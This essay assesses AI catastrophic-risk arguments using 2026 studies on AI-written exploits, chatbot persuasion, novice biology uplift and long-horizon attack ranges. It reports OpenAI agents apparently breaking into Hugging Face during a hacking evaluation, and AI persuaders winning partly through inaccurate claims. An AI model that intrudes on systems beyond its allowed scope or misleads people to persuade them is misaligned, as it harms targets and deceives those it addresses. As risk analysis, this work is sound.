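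Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, saw the same improvement when it tested Mythos on more than fifty of its own code collections. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Cloudflare says that other leading models found a fair number of the same flaws, but they would describe a flaw thoughtfully and then stop before completing an attack. Mythos could combine several minor flaws into a serious attack. It wrote the code, ran it, read the error when it failed and tried again.

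That is recombination, and it's much stronger evidence than GPT-4's ability to mix five skills in one short text, because the steps of an exploit depend on each other and the exploit either works or fails. Chollet's doubt that models can recombine what they've learned at the moment of use was probably the best objection to AI hacking in 2024. It's now a weak one, at least when the model can run its own code.

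An attacker may not have to find a flaw, because a patch shows where one was. Researchers at Anthropic gave Mythos a list of 100 known Linux flaws from 2024 and 2025, and it picked 40 that looked exploitable. It then wrote working exploits for more than half of them, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new AI model finds and exploits zero-days across every major OS*. One exploit took less than a day and cost under $2,000. Published walkthroughs may have helped with some of the exploits.

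A later test largely removed that problem by using flaws in Firefox and Windows disclosed in January and February 2026, after the models' knowledge cutoffs. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) describes the work as taking hours instead of weeks. Anthropic reports that Mythos, working from 21 Windows kernel patches without the source code, built eight complete exploit chains that took a limited user to full control. The company's public models could also write exploits with their safeguards turned off, though fewer.

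In 2017 the attackers had Microsoft's patch but also needed the leaked exploit, whereas now the patch might be enough. Installing patches faster would help, and Cloudflare knows of more than one security team that aims to do it within two hours of a flaw's disclosure. But Cloudflare says testing a patch can take a day, and teams that skip the test may cause a worse problem than the flaw.

Neither the eight Windows chains nor OpenAI's 948 flaws would be enough for another WannaCry. A program that spreads by itself needs a flaw that works remotely and without a login, and these all require the attacker to already have an account on the machine. Infobae's *OpenAI gastó USD 1,2 millones en agentes de IA para hallar fallas* (2026) notes that the Linux flaws by themselves don't let anyone in from the internet. An attacker would first need a stolen password or another flaw.

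Mythos has found at least one of those, a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system. With no help after the first instruction, it found the flaw and wrote an exploit that gave full control to someone without an account. FreeBSD runs on far fewer machines than Windows, but the case shows that AI can find this kind of flaw. Such finds may not be rare either. *Google: AI Is Changing the Pace and Profile of Vulnerability Discovery* (Kovacs, 2026) reports Google's finding that vulnerabilities discovered by AI are more likely to enable remote code execution, which means running one's own programs on somebody else's machine. This could be because people point AI at software that faces the internet, rather than because AI is especially good at finding such flaws.

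These abilities also help people who couldn't write an exploit themselves. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos to find a remote attack overnight and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. AI attacks have also happened outside the laboratory. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a hacking evaluation in July. The UK AI Security Institute uses simulations to test whether models can carry an attack through a whole defended network. That question is mainly about premise 4, that models need nothing further to join tasks together in a world that reacts to them.

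### Ten techniques that experts hadn't seen

Carlini and colleagues write that Mythos's exploits relied on well-understood techniques, though the flaws and the ways it chained them were new. They add that this isn't very comforting, because most human hackers don't invent techniques either.

OpenAI makes the bolder claim that, in a sample of 166 exploits, its researchers found ten techniques they had never seen before. The techniques were also new to outside experts on attacking the Linux kernel. OpenAI hasn't published the details, for safety reasons, so nobody else can judge how new the techniques are.

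ENTER.CO reports that five of the ten were "data-only" attacks, which change a program's data without redirecting its code, and that one was a type confusion, in which a program mistakes one kind of data for another. Security researchers have known about both families of attack for many years, so at least six of the ten seem to be new variations on old families, which is less novel than a new family would have been. But human experts who spend their careers looking for such variations had missed these.

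It's also unclear how many of the exploits used the new techniques. If each technique appeared in only one exploit, more than 150 of the 166 relied entirely on known methods, but a single technique could have been used in dozens. The sample may also be an earlier run, since GPT-5.6 Sol produced exactly 166 exploits in July. If so, the new techniques came from that older model, not the unreleased one in the headlines.

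A pure interpolator shouldn't produce a new technique. Some of the ten may be combinations of published tricks, but the details are secret, so there's no way to tell. The danger from known flaws and known steps is the same either way. If models can also invent techniques, defenders can no longer count on knowing what to expect.

Press coverage of the study mentions no new class of flaw, and neither do Anthropic's conclusions about Mythos. This fits the expectation that AI would do worst at the bottom of the list. But people very rarely find new classes either, and hardly anyone has asked a model to look for one.

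### A single flaw in curl

The best-known evidence against the alarm comes from curl, a small program for transferring data that runs on phones, cars and servers. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, describes it in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) and an earlier post on the same blog. In May, someone with access to Mythos used it to scan curl's 178,000 lines of code and sent him the report, which listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg's team found that three were behaviour the documentation already described, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a real vulnerability of low severity.

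Stenberg concluded that the hype around Mythos was "primarily marketing". Other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, and he saw no sign that Mythos was much better. He added that those tools had found the easier bugs first, and that AI in general finds security flaws far better than older software did. By late May, curl was receiving security reports at four to five times the 2024 rate.

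The single flaw reflected the limits of that one scan more than the security of curl. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* (2026) describes a later release that fixed 18 vulnerabilities, four of medium severity and 14 of low, found through a community effort after the Mythos result. One of them dated from March 2001. The scan had missed nearly all of them. OpenBSD got about a thousand runs, compared with one scan of curl, and a bigger search of curl would quite possibly have found more.

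Curl still limits premise 3, because it shows that decades of careful work can leave very few serious flaws of known types for an AI to find. Its last high-severity vulnerability was published in October 2023, and nobody has publicly reported a successful attack on any flaw in it. But attackers can choose a different target, and the Linux kernel is evidently not as free of serious flaws. The curl scan also tested only the ability to find flaws, while Cloudflare and Anthropic both saw the biggest improvement in turning flaws into working attacks. So even if Stenberg is right about finding flaws, the danger may not be exaggerated.

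A study by Echo, a security vendor, also suggests that no single scan finds everything. Its results need some caution because vendors gain from showing that customers have a problem. Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, reports that Echo ran Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, an openly downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on the same three open-source projects. After Echo removed duplicates and false alarms, 121 possible flaws remained. Only one appeared in all three models' results, 20 appeared in two, and each of the other 100 appeared in only one.

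This makes it possible to guess how many flaws all three models missed. Biologists have a similar problem when they count fish by catching some, marking them and throwing them back. If they rarely catch the same fish twice, there must be many that they have never caught. For three catches, a standard estimate of the number never caught is

(2/3) × *f*₁² / (2*f*₂),

where *f*₁ is the number caught once and *f*₂ the number caught twice. With 100 and 20, the answer is about 167, so the models may have missed more flaws than they found. The estimate depends heavily on whether the findings are real. If half of the 100 were mistakes, it falls to about 42.

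Mistakes are plausible, because the models rated 45% of the findings as high or critical and only 26% kept that rating after checks. Mitchell also doesn't mention any repeat runs of the same model, so some of the disagreement between models may be luck. Still, after a defender fixes everything one model finds, an attacker with another model may find more flaws. The cheapest search, with GLM-5.3, cost about $22 and found real issues that Mythos had missed, though GLM-5.3 was the worst at judging which flaws an attacker could exploit.

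### How much did people contribute?

Cloudflare's engineers first tried pointing a general coding agent at a codebase and asking it to find vulnerabilities, which didn't work well. In a codebase of 100,000 lines, one session could usefully examine perhaps 0.1% of the places an attacker might try before its working memory filled up.

So they built a harness in which one agent maps the code and writes a list of tasks, each combining one type of attack with a particular place to look. About fifty agents work on these tasks at a time. Another agent tries to disprove each finding, and others check whether an attacker could reach the flaw from outside. The harness also sends agents back to neglected areas, because the model tends to drift toward types of attack that have already worked.

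This weakens the claim that the models do it all by themselves, but it does little to make them safer. A criminal can build a harness too, and Cloudflare used Mythos to improve its own. Anthropic's set-up was also much simpler, giving each agent one file and an instruction that amounted to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program". Even that may not be necessary. In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability*, Heelan describes finding an unknown flaw in the Linux kernel in 2025 with OpenAI's o3 model and no harness. The flaw was in Linux's version of the file-sharing system that WannaCry attacked on Windows. Heelan had already been studying that code, though, so he knew where the model should look.

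A search harness that gives each agent a known type of attack to try will mostly find known types of flaw, whatever the model is capable of. The lack of new types of flaw in the 2026 results is therefore only weak evidence that models can't discover them.

### Coverage, or general skill?

Carlini and colleagues think Mythos Preview's hacking abilities followed from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. They write, "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." They also think the improvements that make a model better at repairing flaws make it better at exploiting them. Their explanation differs from the natural assumption that models hack well because the web is full of material about hacking.

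If they're right, this is transfer from one skill to another, which makes the danger greater but suggests that coverage of hacking in the training data isn't the whole explanation. The comparison with Opus 4.6 supports them. Both models presumably trained on much the same public writing about security, but Opus 4.6 wrote two Firefox exploits and the other model wrote 181, so something besides that writing must have made the difference.

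The writing on security may still have been necessary. If two chess students have read the same books, the one who thinks further ahead may win, but both would play worse without the books. Carlini and colleagues themselves credit language models with "encyclopedic knowledge of prior bugs". Comparing two models that were both trained on material about security can't settle whether that material was necessary. A clean test would be to train two equally capable models, one of them without any such material, and compare how well they hack.

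The word "explicitly" also leaves open the possibility that training covered some hacking skills unintentionally. Companies train models to repair software, and someone who has repaired a thousand memory bugs could spot the next one by changing only details of what they did before. By the functional definition, ordinary programming practice therefore covers a good deal of vulnerability-finding. It covers much less of exploit-writing, because programmers who repair a flaw rarely have to exploit it. Mythos improved most at writing exploits, so transfer probably contributed more there than in finding flaws.

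OpenAI's results can't settle the question either. OpenAI calls the model that produced the 948 exploits a cyber model, so it may well have had special training in hacking. GPT-5.6 Sol isn't described that way, yet it produced 166 working exploits in July. In June, OpenAI had reported 24 from GPT-5.5-Cyber, a specialized model. The newer general model seems to have outperformed the older specialist, although the searches may have differed greatly in size.

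For hacking, the balance between training coverage and general skill doesn't change the danger much, because models have plenty of both. The balance matters more in fields where people have published little, because general skill might make a model dangerous there too if the model could check its steps quickly.

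## How much that is new do persuasion and weapon-making require?

An exploit is a piece of text, so a language model can learn to write exploits by reading them. Similarly, the web is full of arguments for and against nuclear power, immigration and inheritance tax, so the training data presumably contains most of what a campaigner would want to say about them. But making a biological weapon requires hands-on laboratory work, and people learn much of that by watching each other. Premise 2 (dense coverage) therefore looks strong for persuasion and only partly true for weapons.

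### Chatbots against debate champions

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 paid online participants. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a partner who argued for it, usually for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. Software chose at random whether the partner was a person or an AI model, such as Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, and the researchers didn't tell participants which. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political.

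The human persuaders ranged from random online workers to some of the best debaters in the world. The table gives the points they gained over the control group, and how much further the AI moved people.

| Human persuaders | Number of persuaders | Points gained | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
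| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics themselves, averaged eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. The AI still beat them, and none of the 275 people who took part in the first two experiments did better than the AI's average. Of the participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person.

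Forty-three of the debaters then came back for two four-hour coaching sessions. They could practise against the AI, see which of their old conversations had changed people's minds, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. They improved by one point, which could easily be chance. The AI's lead over them, measured within each experiment, fell from 6.0 points to 4.1.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after the conversation. The 18 human persuaders came from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for that charity. They increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, while Claude increased them by 21.3 pence.

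Claude therefore did more than three times as well, but that ratio is much less certain than Claude's lead over the canvassers, which the researchers estimate at 14.7 pence. The canvassers' effect was small and could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, so if the lead was 14.7 pence, the true ratio could be as low as about 2 or as high as 11.

### What made the AI persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI won mostly by saying more. Its replies averaged 294 words and started in under a second, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write at the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It also made fewer factual claims per conversation, about 12 instead of about 37.

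This fits the coverage argument well. At human speed, the AI argued about as well as a champion who had trained against it, so it didn't seem to need any rhetorical trick that people lack. It could simply produce much more relevant material in the same few minutes, and we would expect broad training data to help most with recalling such material.

The number of claims can't fully explain persuasiveness, though it accounted for 89% of the variation across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, to fewer than five, yet they tied with a slowed-down AI that made about 12. Perhaps people gave more weight to each of the debaters' claims, or the debaters did something else that worked.

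An earlier, larger study by some of the same researchers, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), had 19 models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Larger models were more persuasive, but ten times as much computing power in pretraining predicted only 1.6 extra points of persuasion. Later training could matter more, since two versions of GPT-4o that were apparently the same size differed by 3.5 points.

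The researchers also trained a separate model to predict which of several draft replies would change a person's mind most, and had the chatbot send that one. This made openly downloadable models 2.3 points more persuasive on average. One with only 8 billion parameters rose from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the older version of GPT-4o. Leading commercial models gained about 0.6 points.

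Telling the model to provide facts and evidence worked best, moving people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for "Be as persuasive as you can". Methods that relied more on psychology, such as moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, did worse than the plain instruction. Telling the model about the listener's politics, background or existing opinion added only 0.4 points on average.

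The listener is the main thing that is new in each conversation, yet knowing about them in advance helped little. The model still had to respond to what people wrote, since a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. But answering a common objection to a common proposal is a new instance of a very familiar task. For short-term changes in opinion, familiar arguments delivered quickly and in bulk seem to be enough, which supports premises 2 and 3 (coverage gives competence on new instances).

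Web text contains millions of arguments but rarely shows whether they changed anyone's mind. The model that picked the best draft learned what persuades people from more than 56,000 conversations in which the effect was measured. Commercial models gained little from this selection, which suggests that either they needed this information less or their drafts were too similar for the choice to matter much.

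Facts about policy don't necessarily get people to act, either. In the group's earlier work, conversations full of information were less effective at producing real political action, so for the charity experiment the researchers told Claude to explain what each donation would achieve.

The AI's claims also didn't have to be true to persuade people. In the 2025 study, telling GPT-4o to focus on information lowered its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. Telling a model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive, so the errors were probably a side effect of making so many claims. But in the 2026 experiments, participants were almost completely unable to tell when their partner was giving false information. An AI can therefore persuade well without being reliable, which makes premise 3 easier to satisfy for persuasion than for work where mistakes have consequences.

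### Fading effects and missing opponents

The changes in opinion mostly didn't last. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants about the same policies again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. When participants in the charity experiment got another £1 about four and a half months later, neither Claude nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on what they gave.

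A single conversation is a weak test of a campaign, because a chatbot could be used on the same people every week at almost no cost. Nobody knows whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or bore people. Unlike most people online, these participants were also paid to stay attentive for 14 minutes.

Participants didn't know when they were talking to an AI, so the experiments can't show how people who distrust AI would respond. The researchers cite earlier evidence that labelling a message as AI-generated doesn't make it less persuasive. But that was about messages, and someone who dislikes talking to chatbots can end the conversation. Still, the AI doesn't seem to have won by passing as human, because slowing it down made it seem more human to participants but less persuasive.

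The experiments' largest omission is probably that nobody argued the other side. Competitive debaters train to answer an opponent, so the experiments didn't use one of their main skills. In an election, a voter might hear from an AI working for each party, and the two could largely cancel out, though they might not if one party has a better model or contacts people first. Whether they would cancel out bears on premise 4 (joining tasks against a reacting world needs nothing further), and these experiments can't answer that.

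The chat rules may also have exaggerated the AI's lead. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human conversations, and the human persuaders couldn't type while waiting for a reply. A real campaigner could paste in prepared paragraphs and send much more information.

Premise 1, that catastrophic harm breaks down into ordinary tasks, is the weakest premise for persuasion. It's hard to see how a temporary change of opinion or a 21 pence donation would lead to mass harm. Persuasion seems more dangerous as one step in something else, such as talking an employee into giving up a password, but participants in these experiments, unlike such an employee, had no strong reason to resist.

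OpenAI seems to have become less worried about persuasion. In late 2023, its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* listed persuasion, cyberattacks and weapons among the risks the company would track. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the categories tracked in the 2025 version are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. To be tracked, a danger must be severe and either immediate or irreversible, among other criteria. Whatever OpenAI's reasons were, a persuasive effect that mostly fades within a year doesn't fit those criteria well.

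### Known weapons and new ones

Biological and chemical weapons clearly could cause mass harm, but making them leaves much less room for error than persuasion does. A wrong step in a laboratory can ruin weeks of work, while a false claim may persuade someone just as well as a true one.

AI companies' safety frameworks commit them to extra precautions once a model reaches certain levels of ability. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic uses two levels, CB-1 and CB-2. A CB-1 model, in Anthropic's words, "could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesize a known weapon". The notes *CB Threat Models* give a fuller definition, which includes help with using the weapon as well as making it and gives an undergraduate science degree as an example of a basic technical background.

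A model reaches the CB-2 threshold for new weapons by "functionally replacing rare expert talent". Anthropic regards the shortage of that talent as the main obstacle to developing such weapons. The threshold used to refer to helping moderately resourced teams with expert support. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, it now requires a model that could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but a model that greatly helped an expert team without replacing its specialists might have met only the old wording.

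The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* makes a similar distinction. A model's capability is High if it significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it creates "a qualitatively new threat vector for severe harm with no ready precedent". In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it gives a novice with some relevant background meaningful help in creating a known threat, and Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. A model is also Critical if it can use connected equipment to carry out the whole process for an already regulated biological threat with no human involved, even though that threat isn't new. OpenAI won't release a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk, and it also requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model.

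On 1 September 2026, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It had said the same of Claude Opus 5 in July. In June, it had described the decision about Mythos 5 as much less clear than for earlier models, because it thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, points out that the judgment depends on evaluations that take a lot of human work. The newest automated test for CB-2 it knew of dated from May. Tests that need scarce experts are hard to repeat for every model release, which currently means every few weeks.

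The frameworks sort weapons by whether anyone has made them before, but coverage depends on whether the training data contains the steps. Making a known weapon may require skills that no one has described in writing. A new weapon might mostly combine published methods, just as an exploit can chain known steps in a new order. Replacing a rare expert could require extrapolation if the expert invents things, but it could also be difficult simply because much of what the expert knows has never been shared outside the laboratory.

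### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is the best public test of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, the researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant methods. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks that together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used a harmless virus and gave participants equipment and goals but no instructions.

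Half of the participants, chosen at random, could use the internet but not AI. The other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people finished that the trial couldn't settle whether AI helped. A trial like this would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in a person's odds of finishing. Specialists and experienced forecasters had expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the other group to succeed.

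The AI group did somewhat better on the intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues divided the later four tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group completed the step. In the cell-growing task, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without. The researchers then combined all the tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing how few people had finished. It estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI probably helped a bit, but it could have made no difference or even made success less likely.

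The gains from help on separate tasks also don't multiply across a sequence. Three gains of 1.4 would multiply to nearly threefold, but the same model's estimate for all three core tasks together was about 1.3. This is a small reason for caution about premise 4, and it arose even though nobody was trying to stop the participants.

The gains look much larger on written problems. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices difficult written biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.2 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with a 95% range from 2.6 to 6.9. The bottom of that range is almost exactly the top of the range in the laboratory trial. The two studies used different tasks and measures, so the comparison is rough, but it is what we would expect if AI knows the written part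 of biology far better than the practical part.

### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people can't easily put into words. In a laboratory, it includes recognizing by eye that cells are unhealthy and keeping a sample free of contamination. Both groups in the trial said YouTube had been more helpful than any single AI model, probably because it's easier to copy a movement than to follow a description of it.

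Where such knowledge is missing from the training data, a model's failure isn't evidence of weak extrapolation. A brilliant person who had read every biology paper but never entered a laboratory would have the same problem. Premise 2 of the coverage argument can therefore fail for a known weapon even if the model generalizes very well. Better extrapolation alone might not close this gap in the data, but recordings of skilled people at work might, which matters to anyone relying on the gap.

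However, the trial doesn't show that tacit knowledge is the main obstacle. Growing cells supposedly depends on tacit knowledge, and the planners expected the task to be hard, but more than half the participants without AI managed it. They learned enough from the internet and practice within eight weeks.

Assembling DNA went much worse, partly because the AI often gave people incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. That is a failure of premise 3, but the task takes place largely in text, so better models could fix it. Hong and colleagues note that newer specialized tools already make far fewer of these errors. Beginners were also poorly equipped to notice the mistakes. Over the weeks, people who had AI came to think it was less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

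The design also can't show whether participants were held back by missing knowledge or by inexperience with hands-on work. A third group that could message a human expert at any time would help distinguish the two. If that group did no better than the others, the obstacle would be carrying out the instructions, and no amount of training data for the AI would fix that. If it did much better, the expert must have known something useful that the AI didn't know or couldn't explain. As far as is publicly known, nobody has run this version.

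Slow feedback makes these problems worse. Participants might have to wait up to a day to learn whether they had assembled their DNA correctly, and they had only 39 sessions in total. Biologists can check their answers, but each check takes much longer than in hacking. Even a model connected to laboratory equipment would have to wait for cells to grow.

The trial probably underestimated some difficulties and overestimated others. Participants had an easier job than a real attacker would, because they didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and the organizers split the work into separate tasks. But 40% of the participants with AI never showed it a photograph of their work, and a determined attacker would presumably learn to use the AI better. An attacker might also have more experience than the participants.

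In a post for METR (2026), one of the trial's senior researchers wrote that the result had led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat, but he warned against judging safety by it alone. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, so the written tests had suggested much more help than the laboratory results did. Companies released four new leading models while the trial was running. The researcher suggests running such trials about twice a year and puts the cost of this one at $1.9 million.

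No laboratory trial of comparable size seems to have been published yet with models from 2026. Hacking results improved greatly from one generation of models to the next, so the 2025 figures may no longer hold for the parts of the work done in text. They may hold up better for the parts that require hands-on skill, but that is a guess until someone repeats the experiment.

There is even less evidence about trained biologists, who need less practical help and are the main subject of CB-2. In a 2026 test by Anthropic, biologists with doctorates averaged 0.64 out of 1 for written protocols when they had AI, against 0.37 when they had only the internet, and even the best plans weren't fully workable. Testing whether expert teams can use AI to design and make something new would be much harder. The researcher writing for METR points out that expert teams are harder to recruit than novices, that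 success is harder to define for novel research than for established protocols, and that research with dangerous uses needs more responsible oversight.

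## Can familiar skills be joined into a long plan against opponents who react?

Harming people on a very large scale would probably require several different jobs, such as finding a software flaw, changing someone's mind and growing cells, done in the right order, perhaps over months, while other people tried to prevent it. If premise 1 (catastrophic harm breaks down into ordinary tasks) is true, such a list of jobs exists. If premise 4 (joining them against a reacting world needs nothing further) is true, a system that can do every job on the list can also carry out the whole plan.

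Premise 4 requires the system to carry out a long sequence of actions and keep adjusting as opponents change the situation. There is now plenty of evidence about long sequences, but very little about adjusting to opponents.

### Blocks under other names

In Blocksworld, an old exercise in AI courses, the solver rearranges stacked blocks into a target arrangement by moving one block at a time. *PlanBench* (2022), a set of planning tests for language models, includes 600 of these problems, with three to five blocks and solutions of 2 to 16 steps. The web has many worked examples, so a model might solve such a problem by remembering how people talk about stacking blocks. *PlanBench* checks for this with Mystery Blocksworld, which keeps the same rules but gives the actions and relations misleading names or, in another variant, random ones. A solver that works only from the rules should do equally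 well on all three versions.

GPT-4 solved 26 of the 600 problems disguised with misleading names (4.3%) and 12 of those disguised with random names (2%). *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) describes a similar drop in older models and suggests that they relied on what the names usually mean. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) reports that, as of September 2024, the best ordinary language model solved 62.6% of the plain problems, but such models still failed almost completely on the disguised ones. A conventional planning program, which searches through possible moves, solved all 600 disguised problems in about a quarter of a second each.

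Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did much better. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports that OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8% of the plain problems, 52.8% of those with misleading names and 37.3% of those with random names. The model still relied on the wording, but it could often solve problems without that help.

Newer models rely on it much less. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, wrote 360 new problems of eight types, some far harder than PlanBench's. The largest Blocksworld problems had 477 blocks, and some solutions took more than 1,000 steps. The models had no tools, and a program checked every plan. The table shows how many problems each model solved, with Scorpion Maidu, a prize-winning conventional planner, for comparison.

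| Solver | Normal names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |

Gemini's high score doesn't seem to come from recognizing the disguised problems. Its written reasoning shows that it consistently recognized four of the eight types from their structure alone, for example by identifying a problem about pushing things around a grid as the puzzle game Sokoban. But the disguise reduced the number of problems it solved by seven among the types it recognized and by seven among the types it didn't. It may still have drawn on general habits learned from other planning problems.

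GPT-5 found one valid plan of 1,729 steps, which suggests that length alone is no longer a barrier. However, the models did best on tasks where the same few actions repeat, and a long plan for such a task can be one short routine used hundreds of times. Gemini did worse than Scorpion Maidu on Sokoban, where a careless push can leave a box permanently stuck.

These results are good evidence for the part of premise 4 about joining steps, at least when the solver knows all the rules. But a burglar or hacker doesn't have a complete list of possible actions and their effects.

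### Thirty-two steps in a row

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests longer sequences on simulated networks called cyber ranges. One range, "The Last Ones", represents a company network. The attacker starts with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected database, through steps such as exploring the network, stealing passwords and moving from machine to machine. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps and estimates that people would need about 20 hours to complete it.

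In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos was the first model to finish the range, which it did in 3 of 10 runs. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos had finished in 6 of 10 runs. According to Epoch AI, the early version came from an internal checkpoint, and the version Anthropic gave its partners was much stronger.

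Two equally good models would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction nearly one time in five, so the increase from 3 to 6 isn't strong evidence of improvement by itself. But in 3 of 10 runs, the newer version also finished a second range, "Cooling Tower", which the early version had never finished.

A simple calculation gives a rough idea of the model's reliability at each step. If the 32 steps are equally hard and independent, and each succeeds with chance *s*, the chance of finishing is *s*³². Finishing 30% of runs then implies *s* = 0.3^(1/32), or about 96.3%, and finishing 60% implies about 98.4%. That difference of two percentage points matters more in longer attacks. In a 96-step attack, the early version would finish about 3% of runs and the newer one about 22%. To have an even chance of finishing a 320-step attack, a model would need a success rate of about 99.8%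 per step.

The steps almost certainly weren't equally hard, though. A model with a 96.3% chance of passing each step would complete about 18 on average, not 22. Its failed runs would have ended after about 12 steps on average, but the seven actual failures averaged about 18. If the steps were equally hard, Opus 4.6's average of 16 would mean finishing about one run in five, but it finished none out of ten. The hardest steps therefore seem to come late in the attack.

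The percentages also depend on how someone divides the work. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the 32 steps into nine milestones, so finishing 30% of runs would imply 87.5% reliability per milestone. The same 30% could also come from a model that never fails at 31 of the steps and succeeds at the other one 30% of the time. In that case, improving at that one step could suddenly make the whole attack reliable, and a defender who protected that step could stop the attack.

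### How long a task can a model finish?

METR measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. A model with a 50% time horizon of one hour completes half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. In May 2026, METR put Mythos Preview's 50% horizon at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

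Suppose a model is equally likely to fail in any hour of work. If it completes half of the tasks that take people 16 hours, it would complete 80% of tasks that take about 5 hours, but only about 0.1% of tasks that take 160 hours, or a month of full-time work. A campaign lasting several months would almost certainly fail. But a model that notices and repairs its own mistakes won't fail at a constant rate, and METR's tasks aren't long enough to show how quickly reliability falls in practice.

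The horizon is also growing fast. AISI estimates from METR's data that the length of software task that models complete 80% of the time has doubled about every 4.2 months since late 2024. At that rate, it would grow tenfold in about 14 months. In February, AISI estimated that the horizon for hacking tasks was doubling every 4.7 months, and both Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 have since done much better than that trend predicted.

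AISI's test has also hit its ceiling. Only six of its tasks take experts eight hours or more, the longest takes 12, and Mythos solved all six every time. But Mythos finished the 20-hour range only 6 times in 10, even with up to 40 times as much text to work with. Although the tasks are too different for a strict comparison, the gap suggests that joining steps across a network was still harder than doing long tasks one at a time. By December that difficulty had largely disappeared, at least on undefended networks.

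### A network with no planted way in

The designers of The Last Ones planted a route through it for attackers to find. The range is therefore weak evidence for premise 1, because people had already broken the attack into steps they knew would work. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder range with no planted route. Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, with encrypted or signed internal traffic, a special workstation for administrators and software that blocks suspicious programs. The model had to recover a scrambled administrator password from the research part of the network, with no login details and no instructions beyond the goal.

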